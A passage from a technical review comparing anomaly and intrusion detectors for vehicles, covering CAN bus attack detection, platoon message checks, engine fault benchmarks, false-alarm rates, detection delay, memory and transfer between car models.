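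On 108 hours of simulated traffic, the physical check classified between 82% and 97% of frames without the forest, depending on the attack and the relation. It caught 99% of replays and of messages from invented "ghost" vehicles, with a false positive rate of 0.005%. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, the check took 0.10 milliseconds, while the forest took 102 milliseconds, longer than the gap between messages.

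In its headline result, CARdea caught 95.35% of attacks with a false positive rate of 0.55%. This result covers only the doubtful frames that the physical check passed to the forest. It is also an average over four kinds of attack (constant values, constant offsets, random values and random offsets), although the abstract gives seven. The lowest recall was 76.5%, for random offsets in speed.

Pesé and colleagues also tested the classifiers on all frames, without running the physical check first. The published recall from this test does not seem to be the share of attacked messages caught. One neural network has a recall of 50%, almost no false positives and an F1 of 0.49, but a detector that caught half the attacks with no false alarms would have an F1 of 0.67. The numbers fit if the researchers averaged the results for attacked and normal messages, because a detector that never raises an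 alarm would then have a recall of 50%.

On this reading, the forest alone caught only about 37% to 53% of messages with a constant offset and about 5% of those with random offsets in acceleration. If the headline figure is the same kind of average, the true recall on doubtful frames would be about 91%.

The forest therefore looks much weaker alone than when used after the physical check. But the doubtful frames may be easier to classify, because at least one message in each has already broken a relation. The forest's inputs also include a plausibility check and a displacement calculated from the physics. Pesé and colleagues don't test the forest without these inputs, or compare the full system with each of its parts on the same messages.

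An attacker who knows the thresholds could exploit the fact that CARdea runs the physical check before the forest. One of the simulated attacks adds the largest error that stays below the physical check's threshold. Under CARdea's rules, a frame in which no message breaks a relation counts as normal, so the forest would never receive these frames, although Pesé and colleagues write that CARdea would forward all of them. Sending a random sample of normal-looking frames to the forest might help, but it would take more computing.

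Constant position offsets are another weakness. If an attacker adds 50 metres to every position, the distances between successive positions are still correct, so only the jumps at the start and end of the attack break a relation. Similarly, a CNN filter that subtracts neighbouring readings responds only where an offset starts and ends.

### Rules and a network side by side

*Physics Joins AI* (Ghiro, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for platoons, in which vehicles follow each other closely and coordinate their speeds by radio. A set of physical rules and a neural network check every message in parallel. Ghiro and his colleagues test the two parts separately as well as together, which shows more clearly what each contributes.

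The rules predict each message from the previous one:

predicted speed = *v* + *a*Δ*t*

predicted position = *p* + *v*Δ*t* + ½*a*Δ*t*²

Here *p*, *v* and *a* are the position, velocity and acceleration in the previous message, and Δ*t* is the time since then. A position error below 20% of the expected movement counts as fully plausible, and one above 30% as fully implausible. For speed, the limits are 10% and 25%. The rules also limit how abruptly the acceleration can change, and reject any sender that claims to be more than 220 metres away, beyond the assumed radio range.

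The network has a convolutional layer followed by an LSTM and uses the last five messages. It is a supervised classifier trained on VeReMi to recognize eight types of false message. To estimate the network's confidence, the system runs it ten times, each time with a random 10% of the outputs in some layers switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary.

If the two parts disagree, the system follows the one with the higher confidence. Suppose the rules classify a message as false with a confidence of 0.6, and the network classifies it as genuine with a confidence of 0.95. The sum is 0.6 − 0.95 = −0.35, which is below 0, so the system accepts the message.

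| Detector | Genuine messages flagged | False messages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 9.5% | 13.6% |
| Network alone | 1.0% | 6.3% of replays, at most 0.4% of other types |
| Both | less than 0.05% | 6.2% of replays, at most 0.3% of other types |

On VeReMi, the network makes most of the detections, and adding the rules mainly removes its false alarms. This is valuable because a car in a platoon receives about ten messages a second from each nearby vehicle. The rules hardly improved recall. A replayed message contains values that were once genuine and, if the delay is short, are still nearly correct.

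The published results for the combined system probably count any alarm on a false message as correct, even if it names the wrong attack. They suggest that the system almost never confuses one type of attack with another, although the network alone labelled 14% of constant-position messages as a different attack. The rules can't have corrected those labels, because they only decide whether a message is false.

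The gain from the rules is larger than the gain from the Kalman filter in van Wyk's experiments, which raised the F1 of a fully trained CNN by only about 0.02. The size of the gain may depend on how much the two detectors' mistakes differ. Combining detectors removes one detector's false alarm only if the other gives the message a high probability of being genuine.

Ghiro and colleagues then tried the system on simulated motorway platoons of four vehicles, without retraining the network, which had learned from city traffic. The vehicles drove at about 100 km/h with gaps of around 15 metres. When a vehicle sent constant positions, random positions or a false stop, every run without a defence ended in a collision, but no run did with the detector and a procedure for widening the gaps. Random speeds and small offsets never caused a collision even without the defence, so those attacks provide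 little evidence of how well it works.

Some collisions still occurred when a vehicle replayed messages from its neighbours. The network made most of the detections in these attacks, and it usually needed five false messages, or half a second, to raise an alarm. For most other attacks, the system raised an alarm at the first false message.

### Where a physical model is wrong or unavailable

The rules' 9.5% false positive rate on VeReMi shows how a correct physical law can give bad predictions when messages are infrequent. Vehicles in that dataset send only one message a second, and the rules assume constant acceleration between messages. If a car travelling at 5 metres per second starts braking at 4 m/s² just after sending a message, it moves 3 metres in the next second instead of the predicted 5. The error is 40% of the expected movement, so the rules treat a genuine message as fully implausible.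 With a message every 0.1 seconds, the position error would be only 2 cm, or 4%.

The simulation also adds errors, because a simulated car can turn 90 degrees within a tenth of a second. About 10% of message pairs in VeReMi imply movements so implausible that the rules give no result, and only the network classifies them. Ghiro and colleagues expect the rules to work better on messages sent according to the actual radio standard.

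Inside the car, the relations are often more complicated. A digital twin is a simulation that runs alongside a real machine and predicts what its sensors should report. Suppose a detector compares CAN data from the powertrain (the engine, gearbox and other parts that drive the wheels) with a digital twin's predictions, and catches most masquerade attacks. It would still be useless as an alarm if errors in the twin made it flag 40% of normal inputs. If one input in 1,000 were an attack, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct, even if the detector caught every attack.

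Gear changes are one reason a powertrain is hard to model. If the wheels have a circumference of 2 metres, a car travelling at 20 metres per second turns them 600 times a minute. With an overall gear ratio of 4, the engine should run at 2,400 revolutions per minute, and a reported 4,000 would be suspicious. But when the driver presses the clutch, the engine and wheels turn independently, so 4,000 is possible. A model that doesn't include the clutch position would raise a false alarm at many gear changes.

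On many CAN buses, a physical check is impossible because the detector's designer can't decode the payloads. Even when decoded, some signals, such as the one for the reversing lights, follow no useful physical law. If the signals are available but the formula relating them isn't, a network such as CANet can learn from normal data which signals change together.

Even a perfect physical model only tests whether the reported values are consistent with each other. An attacker could invent a car that moves 2 metres every 0.1 seconds, with a reported speed of 20 metres per second and an acceleration of 0, and all three of CARdea's relations would hold. Pesé and colleagues acknowledge that their check may fail if an attacker falsifies position, speed and acceleration together, and propose also checking the strength of the received radio signal. A message that gives a position 20 metres away but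 has a signal as weak as one from 200 metres would then be suspicious.

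## Which method wins when several are tested on the same data?

None of the four methods consistently performs best across datasets. The choice of vehicle or input features usually affects the results more than the choice of method.

### Why scores from separate papers can't be ranked

Wang and colleagues' one-class SVMs reached an AUC of 0.98 on vehicle speeds and positions, and SelfOracle's variational autoencoder reached 0.92 on camera images. These scores don't show that the SVM is the better method, because the SVMs detected injected sensor errors while SelfOracle predicted crashes in bad weather. F1 scores are even harder to compare, because they also depend on the threshold and on the share of anomalies in the test set.

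Surveys that collect published scores have the same problem. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2025) examined 53 CAN detectors in *Vehicular Intrusion Detection System for Controller Area Network* and found that none of the earlier surveys they reviewed had re-run the detectors it covered.

Koltai and colleagues re-ran five CAN detectors, training all of them on attack-free traffic. Their one-class SVM, which uses message identifiers and frequencies, had an F1 of 0.98 on Car-Hacking, 0.79 on attacks against an Opel Astra and 0.98 on recordings from a Volvo. The Volvo score is misleading because few one-second windows in that data are free of attacks, so a detector that flags nearly everything gets a high F1. The SVM's balanced accuracy on the Volvo data, the average of recall and the share of normal inputs not flagged, was only 57%, where chance is 50%.

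The ranking can also depend on the mix of attacks. Of the three detectors that Koltai and colleagues scored by type of attack, the SVM had the best F1 on floods of messages (0.94) and the worst on replays (0.03). Results can also vary by car. A detector based on D'Angelo and Ficco's association rules had an F1 of 0.89 on a Renault Clio and 0.30 on the Opel, although the dataset's creators had used the same attacks on both.

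In the same study, the better of two autoencoders depended on the dataset. On SynCAN's synthetic signals, the LSTM-based CANet and the convolutional CANShield had similar F1 scores of 0.88 and 0.86. On ROAD, which comes from a real car, CANShield did much better, scoring 0.66 against CANet's 0.16. On CrySyS, also from a real car, CANet did slightly better, scoring 0.31 against 0.27. Koltai and colleagues suspect that CANet's shared layers handle ROAD's more varied signals poorly, and tuning the settings hardly helped.

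The one-class SVM's F1 of 0.96 on ROAD doesn't show that it beats the autoencoders. The SVM works on raw messages, whereas Koltai and colleagues tested the autoencoders on attacks that alter decoded signals.

### EngineAD: real engine faults in 25 trucks

Most comparisons rely on injected anomalies, but *EngineAD* (Hojjati, Roth and colleagues, 2026) used engine faults that occurred naturally. Logging devices recorded readings from thirteen engine sensors, including pressures, temperatures and fuel rate, on 25 trucks of the same model from August to February. Technicians then used the sensor traces and maintenance reports to label the periods that showed signs of a developing fault.

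The researchers kept only the periods when the engine was running, resampled the data to one reading per second and cut it into five-minute windows without overlap. To protect the company's data, they replaced the thirteen signals with eight principal components, which are weighted sums of the signals that together keep 95% of the variance. Each window therefore holds 300 × 8 = 2,400 numbers, which every detector receives as a single list.

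The researchers trained nine detectors separately for each truck, using 70% of its normal windows. The test set contained the remaining normal windows and all the faulty ones. For methods that needed a threshold, such as the autoencoder, the researchers set it so that 5% of training windows exceeded it.

The table gives F1 scores for four of the detectors on selected trucks. The simplest detector measures only how far a window is from the average normal window, which is the centre of a single cluster.

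| Truck | Single cluster centre | One-class SVM | Autoencoder | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 17 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 25 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The other five detectors, which include an isolation forest and the local outlier factor, also averaged 0.64 or 0.65. Scores varied far more between trucks than between methods, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.9 across the 25 trucks, even though all of them had the same sensors. An engineer who tested two detectors, each on a different truck, would therefore learn almost nothing about which was better.

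An average F1 of 0.65 may also be less impressive than it looks. Hojjati and colleagues call the test sets balanced but don't give the number of faulty windows. If half the windows were faulty, a detector that flagged every window would have an F1 of 0.67.

The autoencoder beat the one-class SVM on seven trucks, tied on one and lost on 17. It won on exactly the trucks where the SVM scored 0.50 or less. Hojjati and colleagues take the result on truck 25 as a sign that deep networks are useful in hard cases, though Deep SVDD, which is also a neural network, did no better than the SVM on that truck.

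The thresholds are another possible explanation. With about 5 million weights, the autoencoder probably fits its training windows so closely that its threshold is too low, which would make it flag more windows of both kinds.

Suppose half the test windows are faulty. On a hard truck, a detector that flags 16% of faulty windows and 5% of normal ones has an F1 of 0.26. If a lower threshold raises these shares to 30% and 20%, F1 rises to 0.40, even though a larger share of the alarms are false. On an easy truck, if a lower threshold raises the shares from 90% and 5% to 95% and 20%, F1 falls from 0.92 to 0.88. This resembles the pattern on trucks 25 and 19, though the autoencoder's large deficit on truck 7 probably has another cause. AUC scores would help separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only F1.

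The anonymised components may have hidden some faults. Principal components keep the directions with the most variance, so they can discard a small difference between two sensors that normally agree, even if that difference is the only sign of a fault.

EngineAD also can't show whether modeling time order would help. The study included no LSTM or CNN, and its autoencoder is fully connected, so it treats the same event in the first and fourth minutes as two unrelated patterns.

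### LSTM, gated recurrent and convolutional predictors on Renault data

A comparison from Renault covers the networks that EngineAD leaves out. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Cars CAN Sensors Time Series*, Cherdo, Miramond and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs, gated recurrent units (GRUs) and CNNs to predict the next reading of 85 signals. The data came from four months of track tests with one Alpine sports car and were averaged to one reading a second. Rules written by experts produced 3,683 anomaly labels from five of the signals. All the labelled anomalies concerned oil pressure, for instance when it failed to rise with engine torque.

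To compare the networks, Cherdo and colleagues used the labels to choose a threshold for the prediction error. An alarm counted as correct if it came within a set time of a labelled moment. When that time was 60 seconds, the three kinds of network performed almost equally well. All nine networks had an F1 between 0.265 and 0.268 and caught 24% to 25% of the anomalies, with almost no false alarms.

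More accurate predictions barely improved detection. The smallest CNN's mean squared error was 0.012, six times that of the larger GRUs, but its F1 score was only 0.002 lower. Normal readings that are hard to predict raise the average error but don't make faults easier to find.

The networks did differ in how much computation they needed. The smallest GRU used 40,600 multiply-and-add operations per prediction, the smallest LSTM 52,600, the smallest CNN 102,240 and the largest CNN 450,432. The smallest CNN has only about a quarter as many weights as the smallest GRU, but it applies them at many positions and repeats the work for each new window. Storing the filter outputs from earlier windows could avoid much of this repetition and might remove the CNN's disadvantage.

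The low recall is partly due to the threshold rule, which maximised recall divided by the false positive rate. This ratio becomes infinite if the detector raises one correct alarm and no false ones, so the rule favours very high thresholds. The published scores are also inconsistent, since a recall of 25% without false alarms gives an F1 of about 0.4 by the usual formula, not 0.27. These problems make the level of the networks' scores less informative than the tie between them.

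Cherdo and colleagues also tried a method that compares recent prediction errors with those over a longer period, rather than using labels to set a threshold. An LSTM with only ten units caught 86% of the anomalies this way. In the text, they report a false positive rate of 0.061%, but also one false alarm every 16 seconds, which is 6.1% at one reading a second.

At that rate, random alarms would fall within 60 seconds of a labelled moment more than 99.9% of the time. This comparison is rough because real alarms tend to come in bursts, but the 86% is still poor evidence that the LSTM detected the oil-pressure problem. The 60-second limit has much the same effect as point adjustment.

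### Trajectories: two benchmarks with opposite results

Two studies by overlapping teams at Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University compared autoencoders with one-class SVMs on vehicle paths. *Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories for Automated Driving* used a simulated two-lane motorway, where people drove two cars by remote control. The detectors trained on 80 normal scenes. The test scenes included 11 kinds of abnormal driving, such as tailgating and driving the wrong way.

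*A Benchmark for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectories* trained its models on 205,942 real sequences from city streets. For each of the 160 test sequences, a person steered one simulated car through a replay of real traffic. Half of the test sequences contained abnormal driving.

The table gives the AUC of the methods that appear in both studies. The simplest method assumes that a car keeps its initial speed and direction. The graph autoencoder lets each vehicle's features depend on those of its neighbours.

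| Method | Simulated motorway (2021) | City streets (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed and direction | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| LSTM autoencoder, one vehicle | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Graph autoencoder, all vehicles | 0.75 or 0.82, depending on the loss | 0.77 |
| One-class SVM on the graph autoencoder's code | 0.86 | 0.59 |

On the motorway, the one-class SVM and the assumption of constant speed both beat every autoencoder. On city streets, the autoencoders were ahead and the SVM did badly, even though the researchers had chosen its settings using 20% of the labelled test data. The SVM had this unfair advantage in both studies.

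Differences in the inputs may explain the reversal. The graph autoencoder received the change in position at each step, which is proportional to velocity, in the motorway study, but it received positions in the city study. A third autoencoder in the city study used changes in position and a road map, and a one-class SVM on its code reached 0.73, compared with the 0.59 in the table. Neither study varied the input alone, so this explanation is a guess.

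The motorway study also tried kernel density estimation on the same latent code. Its AUC was 0.86, almost the same as the SVM's, which fits the close mathematical relation between the two methods. On city streets, training the autoencoders with a Deep SVDD objective gave AUCs of 0.69 to 0.72. These results were more consistent than those from adding an SVM afterwards, but still below those from plain reconstruction.

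Information about other vehicles helped on the motorway but not in the city. On the motorway, one version of the graph autoencoder scored 0.75 with this information and 0.58 without it. In the city, an LSTM autoencoder that received only one vehicle's path did as well as networks that also received data on neighbouring vehicles or the map. This is surprising because many of the city anomalies, such as tailgating, are abnormal only in relation to other cars.

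None of these detectors was close to practical use. To catch 95% of abnormal moments, the best one would have flagged 50% of normal moments on the motorway and 76% in the city.

### Simple correlation detectors on ROAD's masquerade attacks

A neural network for detecting masquerade attacks should at least beat a simple check of how signals move together. Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024) tested four such checks on ROAD in *Benchmarking Unsupervised Online IDS for Masquerade Attacks in CAN*. Each calculates the correlation between every pair of decoded signals in a short window. If an attacker changes the wheel-speed signals, for example, the four signals may no longer rise and fall together.

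No method did well on every attack. The strongest method groups correlated signals into a tree of clusters and compares the tree with one from normal driving. Its average AUC across all window settings was 0.66 for the false coolant warning but 0.35, worse than chance, for the false wheel speeds. A simpler method, which checks whether pairs of signals keep the same order from most to least correlated, averaged 0.71 on the wheel speeds.

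Moriano and colleagues report an AUC of 0.73 for the tree method, which is the average of its best result on each of the five attacks. Choosing the best window setting for each attack requires labels. If we average over all the settings instead, the AUC is about 0.54, barely above chance.

Some of the best results also come from very little data. For the coolant attack, the tree method's AUC was 1.00 when the four-second windows started 4 seconds apart and 0.00 when they started 3.8 seconds apart. The recording is only 26 seconds long and yields about six windows at either setting, so a slight shift in where they begin can reverse the result.

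These checks are a minimum baseline for neural networks. At their fastest settings, the checks took about 0.3 to 8 milliseconds per window on a server processor. Moriano and colleagues argue that changing vehicle data make it hard for deep networks to extract useful features, but they didn't test any such networks.

### Eight visual detectors on synthetic road scenes

In *AD4AD*, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) compared eight detectors on camera images from AnoVox. They used 1,850 simulated frames from ten road scenes, and about 15% of the frames contained an unexpected object. They trained the detectors only on normal frames. Most of the detectors compare features from a pretrained network, and the researchers swapped this network to separate its effect from the detector's.

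Several detectors distinguished normal from anomalous frames almost perfectly. PatchCore, which stores examples of normal image patches and measures the distance to the nearest one, had an AUC of 0.99 with all four pretrained networks, but it was very bad at locating the anomalous object. Its average precision per pixel (the area under the precision-recall curve) was between 0.02 and 0.09, compared with 0.66 for Dinomaly, which uses a transformer to reconstruct the features of normal images rather than their pixels.

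Genilotti and colleagues attribute PatchCore's failure to its lack of positional information. PatchCore's stored examples don't record where each patch came from, but a patch of car paint that is normal in the next lane may be anomalous in the middle of the autonomous vehicle's own path.

Changing the pretrained network could matter as much as changing the detector. CFA, which fits spheres around normal features, had the best score of all for locating objects, 0.68, when it used a large CNN. With a transformer of similar overall size, that score fell to 0.47 and its AUC for whole images fell from 0.96 to 0.72. The same change raised the location score of PaDiM, which uses the Mahalanobis distance, from 0.28 to 0.46. PaDiM also scored 0.46 with MobileNet, a much smaller CNN, which cut its memory use from 3.9 GB to 13 MB.

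The near-perfect image scores may overstate how well the detectors work, because ten scenes offer little variety and near-identical neighbouring frames may have ended up in both the training and test data. Even on these scenes, the detectors tended to miss small or distant objects, and bends in the road sometimes produced false patterns in the anomaly map.

The study tested neither a plain autoencoder nor a one-class SVM. Genilotti and colleagues left out autoencoders that reconstruct pixels because these can reproduce anomalies too well and need a lot of computation. The first reason agrees with Bouman and Heskes, but the benchmark provides no evidence for it.

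### Where the comparisons agree

The table summarises the comparisons. All the detectors in it trained without labelled anomalies, although some researchers used labels to choose thresholds or settings.

| Source and data | Anomalies | Methods | Metric | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hojjati and colleagues: 25 trucks | Real engine faults | One-class SVM, autoencoder, Deep SVDD and six others | F1 | All average 0.64 or 0.65 |
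| Cherdo and colleagues: one Renault car | Real oil-pressure problems, labelled by rules | LSTM, GRU and CNN predictors | F1 | All about 0.27; the smallest GRU needs the least computing |
| 2021 trajectory study: simulated motorway | Staged in a simulator | Autoencoders, one-class SVM, constant speed | AUC | SVM 0.86, best autoencoder 0.82 |
| 2022 trajectory benchmark: city streets | Staged in a simulator with real traffic | Autoencoders, one-class SVMs, Deep SVDD | AUC | Best autoencoder 0.77, best SVM 0.73 |
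| Koltai and colleagues: ROAD and CrySyS | Attacks on real cars, some edited afterwards | LSTM and convolutional autoencoders | F1 | Convolutional wins on ROAD, LSTM on CrySyS |
| Moriano and colleagues: ROAD | Edited masquerade attacks | Four correlation checks | AUC | Best method changes with the attack |
| Genilotti and colleagues: AnoVox | Simulated objects | Eight visual detectors | Average precision per pixel | Best 0.68, but it depends on the pretrained network |

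Crude baselines did well wherever researchers included them. On the truck data, scoring each window by its distance from an average window came within 0.01 of the best detector. On the simulated motorway, a baseline that assumed constant speed beat every autoencoder. SelfOracle's simplest autoencoder also came close to its best one. A new network's score is therefore hard to interpret unless its developers also report a simple baseline.

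The studies also give little reason to prefer a larger network. Cherdo and colleagues gained almost nothing from tripling the number of LSTM units, and a larger CANet did worse on SynCAN. For images, PaDiM worked better with the small MobileNet than with the large CNN.

The evidence that the methods tie is strongest for engine faults, where their average results across 25 trucks were almost identical. This tie applies only to detectors that receive the same flattened windows. A method with extra information can still clearly outperform the others, as CANet did against single-signal models.

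### Pairings that remain untested

None of these studies tests all four methods on the same vehicle data with the same inputs. EngineAD tests an autoencoder and a one-class SVM, while the Renault study tests an LSTM predictor and a convolutional predictor. Running the Renault predictors on EngineAD's windows would provide much of the missing comparison, and reporting AUC as well as F1 would remove the doubt about how thresholds affect the results.

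Wang and colleagues' study of one-class SVMs and van Wyk's study of CNNs used recordings from the same Michigan programme, but with different signals, anomalies and measures. A fair test would give both methods the same Kalman filter errors and include a type of fault missing from the CNN's training data.

None of these comparisons tests the correlation checks and the autoencoders on the same masquerade windows from the ROAD dataset. For images, training a one-class SVM on the same pretrained features as PaDiM would show whether a learned boundary improves on PaDiM's Mahalanobis distance.

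The comparisons on real faults also used data from ordinary vehicles. Automated vehicles may drive more regularly, and these comparisons can't show whether that would favour LSTMs or the simple baselines.

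## Can these detectors work in a vehicle on the road?

Even a low false positive rate can make a detector useless in a car. Khandelwal and Shreejith (2026) report in *Deep Defence on Wheels* that a fast CAN bus carries more than 2,000 messages a second. A detector that checks every message and wrongly flags 0.1% of the normal ones would raise about two false alarms a second, or 7,200 an hour.

Khandelwal and Shreejith's own detectors would raise fewer false alarms an hour than that, but possibly still too many. The first is an LSTM trained as a supervised classifier. On 620,200 messages from the Car-Hacking dataset, it made 11 errors, including 7 false alarms among 502,591 normal messages. At 2,000 messages a second, that false positive rate of 0.0014% would produce about 100 false alarms an hour.

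The second is a convolutional autoencoder that trains only on normal data. It checks the identifiers of 100 messages at a time, or 20 blocks a second at the same traffic rate. In recordings from a Chevrolet Spark, it flagged 27 of 1,504 normal blocks, or about 1,300 false alarms an hour. On a Hyundai Sonata, it flagged none of 1,785, but those blocks cover only 90 seconds of traffic. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent trials produce no errors, the true error rate is below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The Sonata result is therefore consistent with up to 120 false alarms an hour. To show that a detector raises fewer than one false alarm in 100 hours, an engineer would need about 300 hours of normal driving with no false alarms.

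### Waiting for several alarms in a row

The obvious remedy is to raise an alarm only after several flagged messages in a row. The table shows how this affects the 7,200 false alarms an hour. The second column applies if errors are independent. The third applies if they come in runs, where each wrongly flagged message has a 50% chance of being followed by another, and each run is counted as one alarm.

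| Flagged messages required | False alarms an hour, independent errors | False alarms an hour, errors in runs | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,200 | 3,600 | none |
| 2 | 7.2 | 1,800 | 0.5 ms |
| 3 | 0.007 (one in 139 hours) | 900 | 1 ms |
| 10 | practically none | 7 | 4.5 ms |

The third column is more realistic, because whatever makes a normal message look odd, such as a steep hill or an icy road, usually lasts much longer than one message. Overlapping windows make this worse, since neighbouring windows share most of their readings and tend to get nearly the same score.

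The delay also grows if the rule applies to each identifier separately. For an identifier that appears every 0.1 seconds, waiting for three flagged messages adds 0.2 seconds. A car moving at 30 metres per second travels 6 metres in that time.

The alarm might never sound if the real control unit keeps sending during a spoofing attack, because its genuine messages arrive between the false ones and break up the run of flagged messages. A rule that requires three flagged messages among the last ten avoids this. If errors are independent, it would give about one false alarm every four hours.

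### What a false alarm can do

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the car does next. If the car only logs the alarm, 100 false alarms an hour would waste an analyst's time. If it discards the data, a single false alarm could cause a crash, as Wang and colleagues warn. Suppose the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², but the following car rejects the accurate report of this and assumes the front car's speed is constant. After one second, the following car overestimates the front car's speed by 8 m/s and places it 4 metres too far ahead.

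Some detectors act directly on the bus. Khandelwal and Shreejith describe one, based on an isolation forest, that responds to a suspicious message by sending an error signal so that the other control units ignore the message. They point out that false positives could disable part or all of a critical function. Losing one brake message matters little if the next arrives a hundredth of a second later. But false alarms may cluster during emergency braking, when the messages matter most, because emergency braking is rare in training data.

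### Detection delay and computing time

Solaas and colleagues found that only 18 of the 203 studies they reviewed reported a detection delay, which they define as the time from the start of an anomaly to its detection. The delays ranged from 0.06 to 6,000 milliseconds. The shortest was for an LSTM tested on the Car-Hacking dataset, where messages arrive about 0.5 milliseconds apart. A delay of 0.06 milliseconds is possible only if the detector flags the first false message, so this number is probably the time needed to process one message.

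The two times can differ by a factor of more than 100. A detector has to collect enough messages before it can compute a score, and it may then have to wait for confirmation. The table separates collection time from computing time for five CAN detectors. The computing times come from Khandelwal and Shreejith, and the collection times assume 2,000 messages a second.

| Detector | Messages per input | Time to collect | Time to compute | Hardware |
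|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khandelwal and Shreejith's LSTM | 1 | none | 0.25 ms | Configurable chip (FPGA) |
| Khandelwal and Shreejith's convolutional autoencoder | 100 | 50 ms | 0.42 ms | Same chip |
| Song and colleagues' CNN | 29 | 14.5 ms | 5 ms | Data-centre graphics processor |
| NovelADS, an autoencoder with convolutional and LSTM layers | 100 | 50 ms | 128.7 ms | Small AI computer (Jetson Nano) |
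| A GRU detector | 5,000 | 2,500 ms | 890 ms | Larger AI computer (Jetson Xavier NX) |

Khandelwal and Shreejith warn against treating these numbers as a fair comparison, since the hardware differs so much. The numbers do show two ways a detector can be too slow. The GRU detector needs 0.89 seconds to process 2.5 seconds of messages, so it can keep up with the traffic, but an attack could be over before it has a full input. NovelADS collects its input quickly but processes messages more slowly than they arrive. After a minute at this traffic rate, it would be working on messages that arrived about 37 seconds earlier.

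Khandelwal and Shreejith's autoencoder avoids a backlog by filling one memory buffer while it processes another. But if an attack begins just before the end of a block, that block may contain too few false messages to trigger an alarm, and the detector then has to wait another 50 milliseconds. The LSTM does not have this delay and can process 4,000 messages a second, twice the assumed load.

Their comparison lists MLIDS, Desta's set of LSTMs, at 275 milliseconds per message on a desktop graphics processor. That is hard to believe because Desta's test vehicle sends about 700 messages a second, and MLIDS would need more than three minutes to process them. The 275 milliseconds may be the time for a whole window of messages.

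Running a quick check first can remove most of the larger model's work, as CARdea's 0.10-millisecond physical check does. *INDRA* (2020), which presents a recurrent autoencoder and times it on an ARM processor, notes that a slow detector can make the car's control programs miss their deadlines, with possibly catastrophic results.

### Memory and energy

The stored model can be small in all four families. The table gives the memory for the learned numbers alone, calculated at four bytes each, or one byte each for the autoencoder. Cherdo and colleagues built the three predictors for Renault.

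| Method | Stored numbers | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM predictor with ten units | 4,800 | 19 KB |
| Smallest CNN predictor | 10,564 | 42 KB |
| Smallest two-layer GRU predictor | 39,984 | 160 KB |
| Khandelwal and Shreejith's convolutional autoencoder | 47,425 | 47 KB |
| One-class SVM with 100 support vectors of 14 features | 1,400 | 6 KB |

The SVM's size grows with its training set, so the last row holds only for a small training set, such as the earlier example with 2,000 windows. Every model also needs working memory while it runs. *Characterization of Neural Networks Automatically Mapped on Automotive-grade Microcontrollers* (2021) reports both kinds of memory, along with run time, for each layer of an LSTM autoencoder. The researchers ran it on three automotive microcontrollers but left the safety requirements for such software to later work.

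Storing weights with fewer bits saves space but changes the anomaly scores. When Khandelwal and Shreejith reduced their autoencoder to eight bits, they had to raise its thresholds from 68 to 73 on the Sonata and from 49 to 52 on the Spark. In one of the Sonata attacks, it caught 94.2% of the attacked blocks, down from 96.8%. An engineer who compresses a trained detector has to set its threshold again and repeat the tests.

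Energy is a smaller problem while the car is moving. The LSTM uses 0.8 millijoules per message and the autoencoder 1.1 per block. Most of this energy goes to keeping the chip on, since the chip with the autoencoder draws 3.11 watts when busy and 2.61 when idle. But the thieves who reached a Toyota's bus through its headlight wiring attacked a parked car, and in a parked car three watts would empty a typical 60-amp-hour, 12-volt battery in about ten days. A detector meant to stop them would have to sleep and wake up when messages appear.

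### Moving a detector to another vehicle

A carmaker would like to train one detector and install it in every model. The evidence so far is discouraging.

Lampe and Meng designed the can-train-and-test dataset to study this question. Each of its four parts has one training set and four test sets, which combine familiar or unfamiliar vehicles with familiar or unfamiliar attacks. In the first part, with familiar attacks, the local outlier factor was 93% accurate on a familiar vehicle and 17% accurate on an unfamiliar one. Because attacks made up only about 1% and 3% of the messages in these two tests, the accuracies imply that the drop came mainly from false alarms, with the detector wrongly flagging about 7% of normal messages on the familiar vehicle and more than 80% on the unfamiliar one.

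Other methods have misleadingly high scores in the same test. A clustering method called BIRCH had the best F1 on the unfamiliar vehicle, 0.962. But its accuracy, precision, recall and F1 all match those of a detector that never raises an alarm, if Lampe and Meng averaged the scores for normal and attacked messages according to how common each is. Such a detector would behave the same way on any car, so BIRCH's score would not be evidence that it can detect attacks on an unfamiliar one.

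Hegde, Reddy and Sheelavant (2026), in *Behavioral Residualization for Unsupervised Intrusion Detection in Automotive CAN Networks*, show why transfer is difficult. They compute 14 features for each identifier, such as the average interval between messages and the number of distinct byte values, and standardise each feature with that identifier's own mean and standard deviation on normal data.

This helps a lot on a familiar car, because a value that is ordinary for the bus as a whole may be very odd for one identifier. A one-class SVM's F1 score on spoofed engine speed rose from 0.00 to 0.89. Even on a familiar car, the threshold was unreliable. Hegde and colleagues set it for a false positive rate of about 1%, but an isolation forest's rate on the Car-Hacking dataset ranged from 0.4% to 14.7% across recordings.

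On another car, the identifiers may be missing or mean something else, and the learned averages no longer apply. When Hegde and colleagues moved the detector between four datasets without adjusting it, the false positive rate was 100% for every transfer. Within the Survival Analysis dataset, the Hyundai Sonata and Kia Soul share 22 identifiers. When moved between these two cars, the detector caught 94% to 98% of attacks but also flagged 25% to 47% of normal windows. The Chevrolet Spark shares only two or three identifiers with the other cars, and the detector flagged every window when moved between it and them.

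These results show that identifiers, like payloads, are specific to each car. This counts against the suggestion, in a survey cited by Koltai and colleagues, that detectors based on identifiers may generalise better than those based on payloads because payloads are so specific to each car. Hegde and colleagues also tried a model that ignores identity and learns only general timing patterns. Its F1 averaged 0.14 on unfamiliar data and was only 0.48 on familiar data, so ignoring identity removed much of the information that makes detection possible.

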